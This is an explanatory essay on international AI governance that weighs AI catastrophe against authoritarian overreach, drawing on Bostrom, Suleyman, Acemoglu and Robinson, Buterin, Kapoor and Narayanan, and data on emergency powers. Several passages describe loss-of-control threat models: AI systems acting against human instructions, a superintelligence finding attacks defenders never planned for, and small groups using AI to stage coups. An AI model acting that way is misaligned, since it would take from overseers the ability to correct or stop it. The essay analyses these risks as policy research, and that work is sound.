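# Preventing AI catastrophe without authoritarian rule, and the case for fast international institutions

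## The two dangers, and why guarding against one can bring the other

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to set common rules for AI across borders and make states and companies follow them. People disagree about how strong it should be because there are two dangers to guard against. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if nobody has the power to stop its most dangerous uses. But whoever has that power could use it to build a tyranny or make an existing one permanent.

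An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, lasting collapse or permanent loss of human control. One route to it is misuse, in which a person, group or state uses an AI system for a destructive purpose. *The AI Power Paradox* (Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, 2023) points out that an application for diagnosing diseases might also be able to create one, and that AI systems are far easier to copy or steal than nuclear weapons. The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot reliably stop them. Most of the worry concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time.

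Authoritarian overreach means using powers granted to guard against AI danger to suppress rights, opposition or rivals, or using those powers beyond what the danger requires. It can take at least three forms, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others. A national government may take emergency powers, such as the power to search data centres or monitor what people do with their computers, and keep them after the emergency has passed. A world authority may grow so strong that no state or population can remove it. A small group, perhaps inside a company or an army, may use AI itself to seize power. Such a group may not have been granted any powers, but its coup is included here because rules that confine the strongest models to a few guarded sites also determine who could attempt one. Any of these could end in lock-in, a political order so entrenched that later generations cannot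 change it.

The two dangers are linked because preventing an AI catastrophe requires some of the same powers as authoritarian rule. To stop a dangerous use of AI before it happens, someone must see it coming, order a halt and enforce the order. A ruler who wants to crush opponents needs the same powers. Denying everyone these powers protects people from such a ruler but leaves no one able to stop the dangerous use of AI.

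### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a stark case for more control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His argument is about technology in general, and he treats AI as one of several possible sources of danger.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

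Bostrom illustrates the idea with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes." In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a little glass had been enough. Szilard could try to keep the secret, but to persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have to tell them why. The American government could ban nuclear physics, but students shut out of the field would guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but it could never find every shard and hidden battery. Bostrom expects the loss of a few cities to lead to paid informants, frequent police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring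 and punishments as harsh as execution on the spot. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

This story differs from real history only in how hard the weapon is to make. Human motives and institutions are the same, yet free societies do not survive. How harsh the controls must be therefore depends heavily on how easily people can get the ingredients. For AI, this may differ between training a model and running one. Governments can restrict the advanced chips needed for training, but Bremmer and Suleyman observe that running a finished model takes far fewer chips. They also noted in 2023 that open-source teams had matched OpenAI's GPT-3, released three years earlier, with models less than one-sixtieth its size.

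The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, the world will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* Preventive policing is the capacity to detect and stop a dangerous act before it happens. States today cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make an illegal act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
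2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
3. *Diverse motivations.* Many people and states act to a large degree from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom names the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

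Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is more than 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a disaster well short of it, if it were the default outcome, would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic control.

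The world could also be vulnerable in ways other than mass destruction by individuals. A technology might give states a reason to strike first, as nuclear weapons would have done if neither superpower had been able to protect its ability to strike back. It might give millions of people a reason to do small harms that add up, as would happen with a much more severe form of global warming. Or it might have a hidden flaw that causes a planetary-scale accident when people use it in ordinary, well-meant ways.

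Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could tempt states into destructive action. In a note, he describes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Misuse of AI by a lone attacker resembles Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. The race, however, could lead to loss of control without anyone intending harm, and watching private citizens would do little to prevent that.

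### Stronger policing and stronger global governance

Bostrom considers milder remedies first and finds that each offers limited protection. Stopping all technological development would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones is worth doing, but where attack stays easier than defence, it only delays the danger.

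Making people less destructive would also reduce the risk less than one might expect. Suppose nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon, and the number could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, each equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would then avert disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. That band covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, or 7 to 8 per cent of the range. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, might cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

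Bostrom concludes that only two changes could protect civilisation against most black balls, namely extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which a guard could observe any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software flags something suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station watches the feed and may question the wearer, send a drone or dispatch police. Citizens may remove the tag only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation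 needs them, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system.

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not estimate what the scheme would cost today. At that price, monitoring the about 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost a little over $1 trillion, which is under 1 per cent of world output if adjusted for price differences between countries, and slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. Many governments could afford a scheme at US$140 per person, and Bostrom thinks it might even save money by cutting ordinary crime.

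Policing inside each country would not be enough, because the state itself may have reason to do the damage, or may decline to watch its citizens. The second remedy, global governance in Bostrom's sense, would therefore need to bind states even where they have strong incentives to defect. He imagines a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions, and a country that refuses universal surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. Such a country, he writes, would be analogous to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven. With both remedies in place, the world authority would compel free countries to watch their own people.

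The argument also places few conditions on who holds the power. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would in theory be satisfactory, and the means need not be fully legitimate. Showing that this capacity is needed therefore doesn't show that an institution with it would be acceptable.

He also doesn't think the world can safely wait for proof of danger. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a disaster could come with only hours or days of warning. One could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a complete apparatus of control that someone would only have to switch on. His partial answer is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. That is possible, though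 he offers no evidence on how often it would happen.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. His paper gives a reason to favour surveillance and global governance, and he says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also describes the risks of these measures. They could protect despots from rebellion, let majorities impose their views on every part of life, and create a world government that a pernicious ideology might capture permanently. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks, and says his argument does not settle policy. He suggests starting with narrower measures in the riskiest fields, such as tracking materials and monitoring scientists in certain biological laboratories.

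### Suleyman's dilemma

Bostrom mostly sets the harms of his remedies aside as well known. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, gives them equal weight in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. The book's central term is containment, which *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down technologies at any stage of their development or deployment. In the opening pages, which appear in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024), he judges that containing AI and synthetic biology does not currently look possible.

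In a passage that Principus reproduces, Suleyman names two outcomes to avoid, "techno-authoritarian dystopia" and "openness-induced catastrophe". He expects the chance of escaping both to shrink as the technology becomes cheaper, more powerful and more widespread. He says complete openness would push humanity off the narrow path between them. But Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* also quotes his warning that "overreach on control is a fast track to dystopia", and he says people must resist overreach too.

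These judgements come from a well-placed executive and rest largely on the historical pattern that almost every foundational technology has become cheaper and spread. Nuclear weapons are an obvious exception. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted only nine states that had them. Bremmer and Suleyman reply that AI is much easier to develop and copy, and that private companies control it. Whether AI can also be an exception probably depends on how long the most dangerous abilities continue to require scarce hardware.

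Suleyman's two warnings are also in some tension. He and Bremmer argue that governance of AI "can have no gaps", because a single malign model could wreak havoc anywhere. Taken literally, that would require a regime that no country or developer could escape, which comes close to the overreach Suleyman wants people to resist. He and Bremmer avoid this extreme by proposing rules that target particular risks and rejecting both maximal constraint, which would forgo the benefits of AI, and maximal freedom.

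In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Nathan Gardels draws a further difficulty from the book, which is that widely distributed technologies erode the legitimacy of the authorities that would have to contain them. He concludes that renovating democratic institutions must come before everything else. On this view, a weak state is itself a danger, even if its weakness helps guard against tyranny.

### The narrow corridor

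The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a general theory of liberty around that point in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) describes their framework as a map with two axes, the power of society and the power of the state. A state far more powerful than society is a "Despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state, and one that barely functions is an "Absent Leviathan". A "Paper Leviathan" has a constitution and formal institutions but cannot enforce its authority. Liberty lasts only in a corridor between despotism and weakness, where an active society holds a capable state, the "Shackled Leviathan", in check.

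The corridor, unlike Suleyman's path, widens as state and society grow stronger together. A state can therefore gain a great deal of power without a loss of liberty, provided that courts, the press, voters and associations gain power to match. The danger arises when either the state or society outgrows the other.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use it to analyse data on its citizens in real time and enforce every rule. Or private groups could gain AGI faster than the state and use it to hide their finances, manipulate elections or coordinate an insurgency.

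Many laws are tolerable partly because the state cannot enforce them everywhere. Cheap monitoring removes that limit, even if parliament passes no new laws. In 2022 the American road safety regulator recalled Tesla's self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who do the same at empty junctions, where police use their discretion. Bullock and colleagues observe that holding people to the same standard as the software would seem draconian.

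AI could also weaken society's side of the balance. Bullock and colleagues cite an argument that industrial employment favoured democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. In a note, Bostrom imagines the reverse, with an AI police force that reliably puts down resistance and robots that replace workers. A ruler with both would depend much less on the population's consent or labour. A group that commanded such systems would also need few human accomplices to stage a coup.

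Bullock and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not measure how far AI has shifted the balance in any country. The model also describes a state and its own society, whereas a world authority has no single electorate, press or civil society to counterbalance it. Bostrom notes that such a body would be even more remote from ordinary people than national governments are. Applying the corridor to an international institution therefore requires finding someone to fill society's role, whether member states, courts, legislatures or the public.

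### The questions a designer must answer

Anyone who designs an international authority for AI has to settle a series of questions, and the earlier answers constrain the later ones.

1. How likely and how grave is each danger, and how much added risk of tyranny is worth accepting to make catastrophe less likely? Bostrom leaves this open.
2. What have governments done with emergency powers in the past, and what made some of them give the powers back?
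3. Which functions does the authority need? Publishing research on risks threatens liberty far less than ordering a company to shut down a model.
4. How can it issue binding orders within hours, days or weeks, without negotiating a new treaty each time?
5. How can members confirm that the others are complying without building something like the High-tech Panopticon?
6. What would make a state or a company obey, including the most powerful ones?
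7. Who can overrule or dissolve the authority, and would they still be able to once it has its full powers?
8. How can states that disagree about rights join the same authority without turning it into an instrument of repression?

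## Weighing the danger of catastrophe against the danger of tyranny

A common way to decide how much added risk of tyranny is worth accepting is to compare expected losses, where the expected loss from an outcome is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. On this approach, a new power over AI is worth having if it reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by more than it adds to the expected loss from entrenched tyranny, with enough to spare for its ordinary costs. In symbols:

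*p* × *C* > *q* × *T* + *K*

Here *p* is the amount by which the power lowers the probability of catastrophe, and *C* is the loss a catastrophe would cause. Similarly, *q* is the amount by which the power raises the probability of entrenched tyranny, and *T* is the loss that tyranny would cause. *K* covers expenses and other losses that arise even when officials behave well, such as inspectors' salaries, lost privacy and delays to useful products.

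In an invented example, a power to license large AI models cuts the chance of catastrophe over some period from 10 to 4 per cent and raises the chance of entrenched tyranny from 2 to 5 per cent. Then *p* is 6 percentage points and *q* is 3. Ignoring ordinary costs, the power is justified unless tyranny would be more than twice as bad as catastrophe. If ordinary costs equalled 1 per cent of the loss from a catastrophe, the power would be justified only if tyranny were no more than about 1.7 times as bad.

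A proposed government power should be judged only by how much it would change the probabilities of catastrophe and tyranny. Proof that AI is extremely dangerous does not by itself justify a power, because the power might do little to reduce the danger. How much a power raises the risk of tyranny also depends on the country. The same licensing law might add very little risk in a country with strong courts but a great deal in one whose president already ignores them.

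### How a small yearly risk adds up

The longer a power stays in force, the more likely it is that someone will abuse it. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that somebody uses it to entrench their own rule. The chance of this happening at least once is about 9.5 per cent over 20 years (1 − 0.995^20) and about 22 per cent over 50 years.

Whether the power passes can therefore depend on how long it lasts. Suppose it averts 6 percentage points of catastrophe risk, all in the first five years, after which better defences make it unnecessary. If it ends then, it adds about 2.5 points of tyranny risk and passes unless tyranny is more than 2.4 times as bad as catastrophe. If it lasts 20 years, it passes only if tyranny is less than about 0.63 times as bad. This arithmetic supports sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless someone renews it.

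Assuming a constant yearly chance of tyranny is a simplification. The chance probably jumps during a crisis or when officials gain new surveillance tools, and it may fall as courts learn to supervise them. The risk of catastrophe also accumulates over the years, so a danger that lasts for decades can justify keeping a power for decades.

### Could strict control of AI chips make things worse?

People who want to slow AI down often leave *q* out. They compare a large risk of extinction with a few years' delay in AI's benefits, so the delay looks trivial. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a specialist in AI computing who advised the American government on chip export controls, objects that the outcome depends on how governments slow AI down. Whoever ran a strict worldwide regime over compute, the processing power used to train and run AI,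 would hold enormous power. In a period when many democracies are weakening, they could make their rule permanent, and the result might be "worse than no future at all".

Strict control of AI chips would mean intruding on people and businesses of every kind, according to thedavidsj, because the chips are general-purpose. Supporters of such controls often point to uranium, which governments already monitor closely. But uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and ignore the people who use the electricity. After months of looking for a technical method that would block only the dangerous uses of AI chips and preserve other users' privacy, thedavidsj concluded that there was probably none.

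This is a good argument against controls that must sort dangerous computing from harmless computing, but it is weaker against a control that stops all industrial AI hardware at once. In *d/acc*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) describes a control of this kind. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer laptops, would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would authorise either every device or none. The aim would be to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

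Nobody would need to know what anyone was computing. The bodies could not exempt a favoured army or company, so a ruler would gain little from a switch that also turned off the ruler's own machines. *K* would be high, because the pause would halt medical research along with dangerous training. The scheme could also fail if someone built unregistered hardware or defeated the trusted chip, because the cheater would then have most of the working compute.

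thedavidsj accepts milder measures, including some export controls and rules that make chip sellers identify their customers. The author believes severe controls would probably add more risk than they remove, but gives no estimate of either figure. The essay does establish that *q* is not zero and that it grows with the severity of the control.

### The state as a source of devastation

A broader objection to Bostrom's remedies is that governments are the most likely cause of devastation. States and conquerors caused most of the man-made disasters that came closest to killing 15 per cent of humanity, his threshold for devastation. By some estimates the Mongol conquests killed a tenth of the world's people. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's population, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions.

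A world government with Bostrom's surveillance system would have greater means than any of these regimes and no rival to stop it. To prevent dangerous inventions for centuries, it would have to stay in power for centuries, which would give it a motive to crush dissent and hold back any technology that might enrich its opponents. It would also want the most destructive weapons for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal to deter states from breaking away.

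A government that can prevent a disaster may not do so. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels that they have full legal power to tax. A world authority might face the same lobbying on a larger scale, and its voters might know even less about what it does.

The historical record is somewhat weaker evidence against strong institutions than it appears. States dominate the list partly because, until recently, only states could kill on that scale, and Bostrom's hypothesis is about what happens when small groups can. Most of the worst regimes also lacked independent courts, a free press and contested elections, so they are evidence about unchecked power more than about strong institutions in general. Bostrom also analyses the surveillance state without endorsing it overall. The objection seems convincing against a permanent world government that watches everyone, but it is much weaker against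 an agency with a limited term that inspects a few hundred data centres.

Buterin writes that "the center is often itself the source of risk," and gives Covid as an example. Research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, though the virus's origin is still disputed, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He makes a stronger point about militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI and which safety laws exempt by default. If he is right, an authority that cannot inspect military projects has a much smaller *p* than its supporters suppose.

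### How likely is a lasting tyranny?

*The totalitarian threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, offers one of the few numerical estimates. The chapter, from a book on global catastrophic risks edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years (passage reproduced by Caplan at Econlib, 2008). Caplan admits this involves a lot of guesswork. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5 per cent per century, a hundredth of the yearly rate in the example above. But the estimate covers the overall risk and does not show how much a particular AI authority would add.

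Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". His evidence is that twentieth-century governments often did more harm than the problems they attacked. Countries that did nothing about poverty frequently became rich through gradual growth, while those that waged total war on it frequently starved.

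That comparison helps only if the danger from AI would also shrink by itself. Poverty tends to fall as economies grow, but economic growth also pays for more powerful AI. Caplan's conclusion also depends heavily on his low estimate of the other risks. In 2008, when he wrote it, nuclear war was the only danger in the book that made him hesitate, even though the book also covered AI.

The danger of tyranny also depends on how long it would last. In a preview of the chapter at Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Internal killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, attributes the end of such regimes to outside forces, resistance at home and gradual changes in values, and warns that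 new technology could help rulers overcome all three. A world government would have no outside enemies in any case. The charity considers permanent totalitarianism less likely than some other catastrophes, though it is very uncertain about this.

A tyranny could also change the chance of a catastrophe. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the same book, highlights the claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. The loss *T* should therefore include any disasters that a tyranny would fail to foresee.

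### Smaller remedies for a vulnerable world

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković looks for answers to Bostrom that need neither mass surveillance nor a change in human nature, and presents them as additions to Bostrom's proposals. The first is to map technologies before anyone invents them. Ćirković points out that new technologies build on existing ones in steps that people can study, whereas Bostrom treats invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn. Unlike a driver who knows nothing about cars, a mechanic with a rough mental map can guess which of thousands of parts has failed. A similar map of possible technologies could show which lines of research lead to danger.

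Such a map would improve estimates of *p*, and it might let governments restrict a few dangerous fields and leave the rest alone. Ćirković concedes that critics may think the task too complex, but replies that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible. That does not show that this task is feasible. A good map would also help attackers, and someone would still need the power to stop people from following its most dangerous branches.

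His second proposal is to fight totalitarianism because it produces people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If the effect is real, oppressive surveillance would create some of the attackers it is meant to catch.

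The evidence for this claim is thin. Ćirković relies mainly on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarian ideology, and he notes that the heroine's main ally is an American billionaire radicalised by deep ecology. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, developed in democratic Japan. Even if he is right, Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that fewer would-be destroyers would reduce the risk only slightly.

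### Extinction is final, but tyranny may not be

Many people who favour strong controls reply that humanity could recover from tyranny but not from extinction. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio addresses Western readers who fear losing an AI race to China. He similarly argues that if humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI, it will not matter which political system anyone preferred. He also warns that advanced AI could keep autocrats in power or even lead to an autocratic world government.

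The reply is sound, but only for some of the outcomes that *C* and *T* stand for. Many AI catastrophes would fall short of extinction. A pandemic that killed 15 per cent of humanity would be appalling, but the survivors could still rebuild. A tyranny that later generations cannot remove is final by definition. So finality is a reason to accept the power when the catastrophe is extinction or permanent loss of control and people could eventually overthrow the tyranny.

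The estimate of *T* should include the chance that a tyranny would end. Suppose that a permanent tyranny would be three times as bad as the catastrophe and a temporary one a tenth as bad, and that one tyranny in three would be permanent. The average loss from tyranny is then about 1.07 times the loss from catastrophe. In the licensing example, where the limit was 2, the power would pass, but it would fail if every tyranny were permanent. How bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction is a moral question that forecasting cannot answer.

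### Resilience and defensive technology

Building resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, may reduce the danger of catastrophe without increasing the danger of tyranny. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) set out an early version of this approach when most proposals focused on restricting what AI systems could do and who could have them. The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available.

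If they are right, the rule should compare a new power with the best alternative, which may be much better than doing nothing. Suppose resilience alone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 per cent, and adding the licensing power would cut it to 4. The power itself then lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points, with the same 3-point rise in the risk of tyranny, so it fails the rule if tyranny is at all worse than catastrophe.

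In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and distributed repairs faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. The change was still painful, and for a time teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk this time.

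On biological weapons, they argue that an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Buterin also makes a political argument for d/acc, his term for developing defensive technology first. He says that free societies do best where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, somebody can pose as the public's protector and stay in power permanently. Good defences could therefore reduce the risk of tyranny as well as catastrophe. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out in two months without compulsion. Air filters have already slowed the spread, pocket devices detect the virus in a room, and only 60 per cent of people need to wear masks when the device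 beeps and stay at home when they test positive. This is a story, not a forecast, but people could work on all of its technologies today.

Restricting access to models may buy little time. Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and that a single breakthrough in cheap training could make the whole system of control ineffective. The gap may be larger for some dangerous skills. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports a joint British and American government test from July 2026, in which the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a benchmark of offensive hacking, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Part of that difference may be due to a decision by Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, to limit such skills in training. Buterin supports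 this kind of restraint because it does not discriminate between users.

Resilience works best against misuse by individuals and small groups, in fields where defenders can prepare. It is much less convincing in these cases:

- *Superintelligent AI out of control.* *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such a system would probably find a better way to attack than any its human opponents had planned for. Kapoor and Narayanan largely avoid this problem because, as they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, they regard superintelligence as usually conceived as incoherent. Readers who disagree with them on that should trust resilience less.
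- *Weapons that strongly favour the attacker.* Bengio notes that someone could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, while defenders were still looking for a cure. Human attackers hesitate because the disease might infect them too, but an AI would have no such worry.
- *States and insiders.* Better hospital software does little to stop two governments from racing to build unsafe systems, or a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

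Resilience is also hard to organise because it needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not known for its competence at this. Some defences, such as tracking materials, also involve monitoring, though far less than watching everyone would.

Better defences also take time to build, so some of their supporters accept limited restraint as well. Buterin calls the hardware pause a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he also came out in favour of building data centres more slowly. He argued that better algorithms will let today's centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two, and that the world needs the extra time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and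 biological threats.

### What to do when people dispute the probabilities

All these judgements depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction-level harm. He thinks this is high enough to demand action but accepts that such surveys cannot settle policy alone. The researchers also answered before the rapid progress of the next three years. Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that AI went from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in that time.

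When the inputs are this uncertain, the rule often can't settle whether to grant a power. Suppose reasonable people think a power would lower the chance of catastrophe by anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points and raise the chance of tyranny by anywhere from 0.5 to 5. Under the estimates most favorable to the power, it passes unless tyranny is at least 20 times as bad as catastrophe. Under the least favorable, it fails if tyranny is more than a fifth as bad. Almost everyone's moral views fall between those limits, so supporters and opponents can each justify their position by choosing estimates from within the ranges.

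Caution is a reason to guard against both dangers, so it does not settle which should count for more. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that AI is safe, but Caplan could demand equally strong evidence that a world authority is safe. The harm from either an AI catastrophe or a global tyranny might be permanent.

People who expect to hold the power are also likely to underestimate the risk that they will become tyrants. Buterin's 2026 essay criticises a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which safety-minded companies race ahead of their rivals, pause at the edge of superintelligence to make it safe, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to an openly nationalist race for dominance, because in both a small group decides that it is good and must therefore reach superintelligence first. According to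 EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he prefers open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

The rule is still useful for comparing designs. If two versions of a power would prevent catastrophe equally well, but one expires after five years or exempts private laptops, choosing between them doesn't require exact probabilities.

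Kapoor and Narayanan offer a rougher test that needs no probabilities. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say a measure is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it acts on harms that have not yet appeared, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and if it bypasses the normal process of government. They also want anyone who proposes such a measure to state its limits in advance, for example whether it would extend to approving every new model or controlling where researchers may travel. A licensing law that a parliament passed after a demonstrated attack would do fairly well on this test, while a secret emergency order against a predicted danger would do badly, even though the order might be right if the danger were real. But evidence about the risk of tyranny is at least easier to find than evidence about the risk of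 catastrophe, because governments have taken emergency powers many times.

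## What governments do with emergency powers

Governments often take emergency powers by declaring a state of emergency, which lets the executive bypass some of the ordinary limits on its authority to deal with an exceptional threat. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Erosion here means any decline in a country's democratic attributes, from gradual losses to outright collapse. The 59 per cent is a relative increase, so if 5 per cent of democracies eroded in a normal year, about 8 per cent would do so under an emergency.

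Some governments rule by emergency methods without declaring an emergency, so counts of formal declarations don't include them. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

### Do emergencies cause the decline?

The correlation does not show how much of the damage the emergencies cause. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), a later version of the study, describes states of emergency as ideal tools for eroding democratic institutions while appearing constitutionally legitimate. A leader who already wants to dismantle democracy therefore has a reason to declare an emergency.

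An invented example shows how much this could matter. Take 1,000 cases, each one democracy in one year. In 100 cases the leader is a would-be autocrat, and democracy has a 20 per cent chance of eroding. In the other 900 the chance is 2 per cent. Would-be autocrats declare an emergency in a quarter of their cases and other leaders in a tenth of theirs, and the declaration doesn't affect the chance of erosion. Democracy then erodes in 5.9 per cent of the cases with an emergency and 3.5 per cent of those without. Erosion is about two-thirds more common in cases with an emergency only because would-be autocrats are more likely to declare one.

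The damage might also come from the crisis that prompted the declaration, since a war or an insurgency can weaken a democracy whatever the law says. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, but a leader's intentions are hard to measure. Lührmann and Rooney accept both explanations, comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse.

Under either reading, it is risky to let the person who would gain the powers decide whether an emergency exists. If emergency declarations cause decline, a second decision-maker would prevent some of them. If would-be autocrats simply declare more emergencies, a second decision-maker would at least take away a convenient tool, although they might find another.

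### Rights during the Covid-19 pandemic

Covid-19 offers a somewhat cleaner test, because the virus reached almost every country within a few months and leaders did not choose when it arrived. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) tracked 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021 for the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish centre that measures democracy. It looked for seven abuses: discrimination, breaches of rights that governments may never suspend, measures without a time limit, limits on the legislature, limits on the media, abusive enforcement and official disinformation. A lockdown did not count as a violation in itself. An index from 0 to 1 combines the seven abuses, and the table shows how many countries fell into each band.

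| Period | No violations | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–June 2020 | 17 | 31 | 59 | 37 |
| April–June 2021 | 34 | 49 | 42 | 19 |
| Each country's worst score | 13 | 30 | 57 | 44 |

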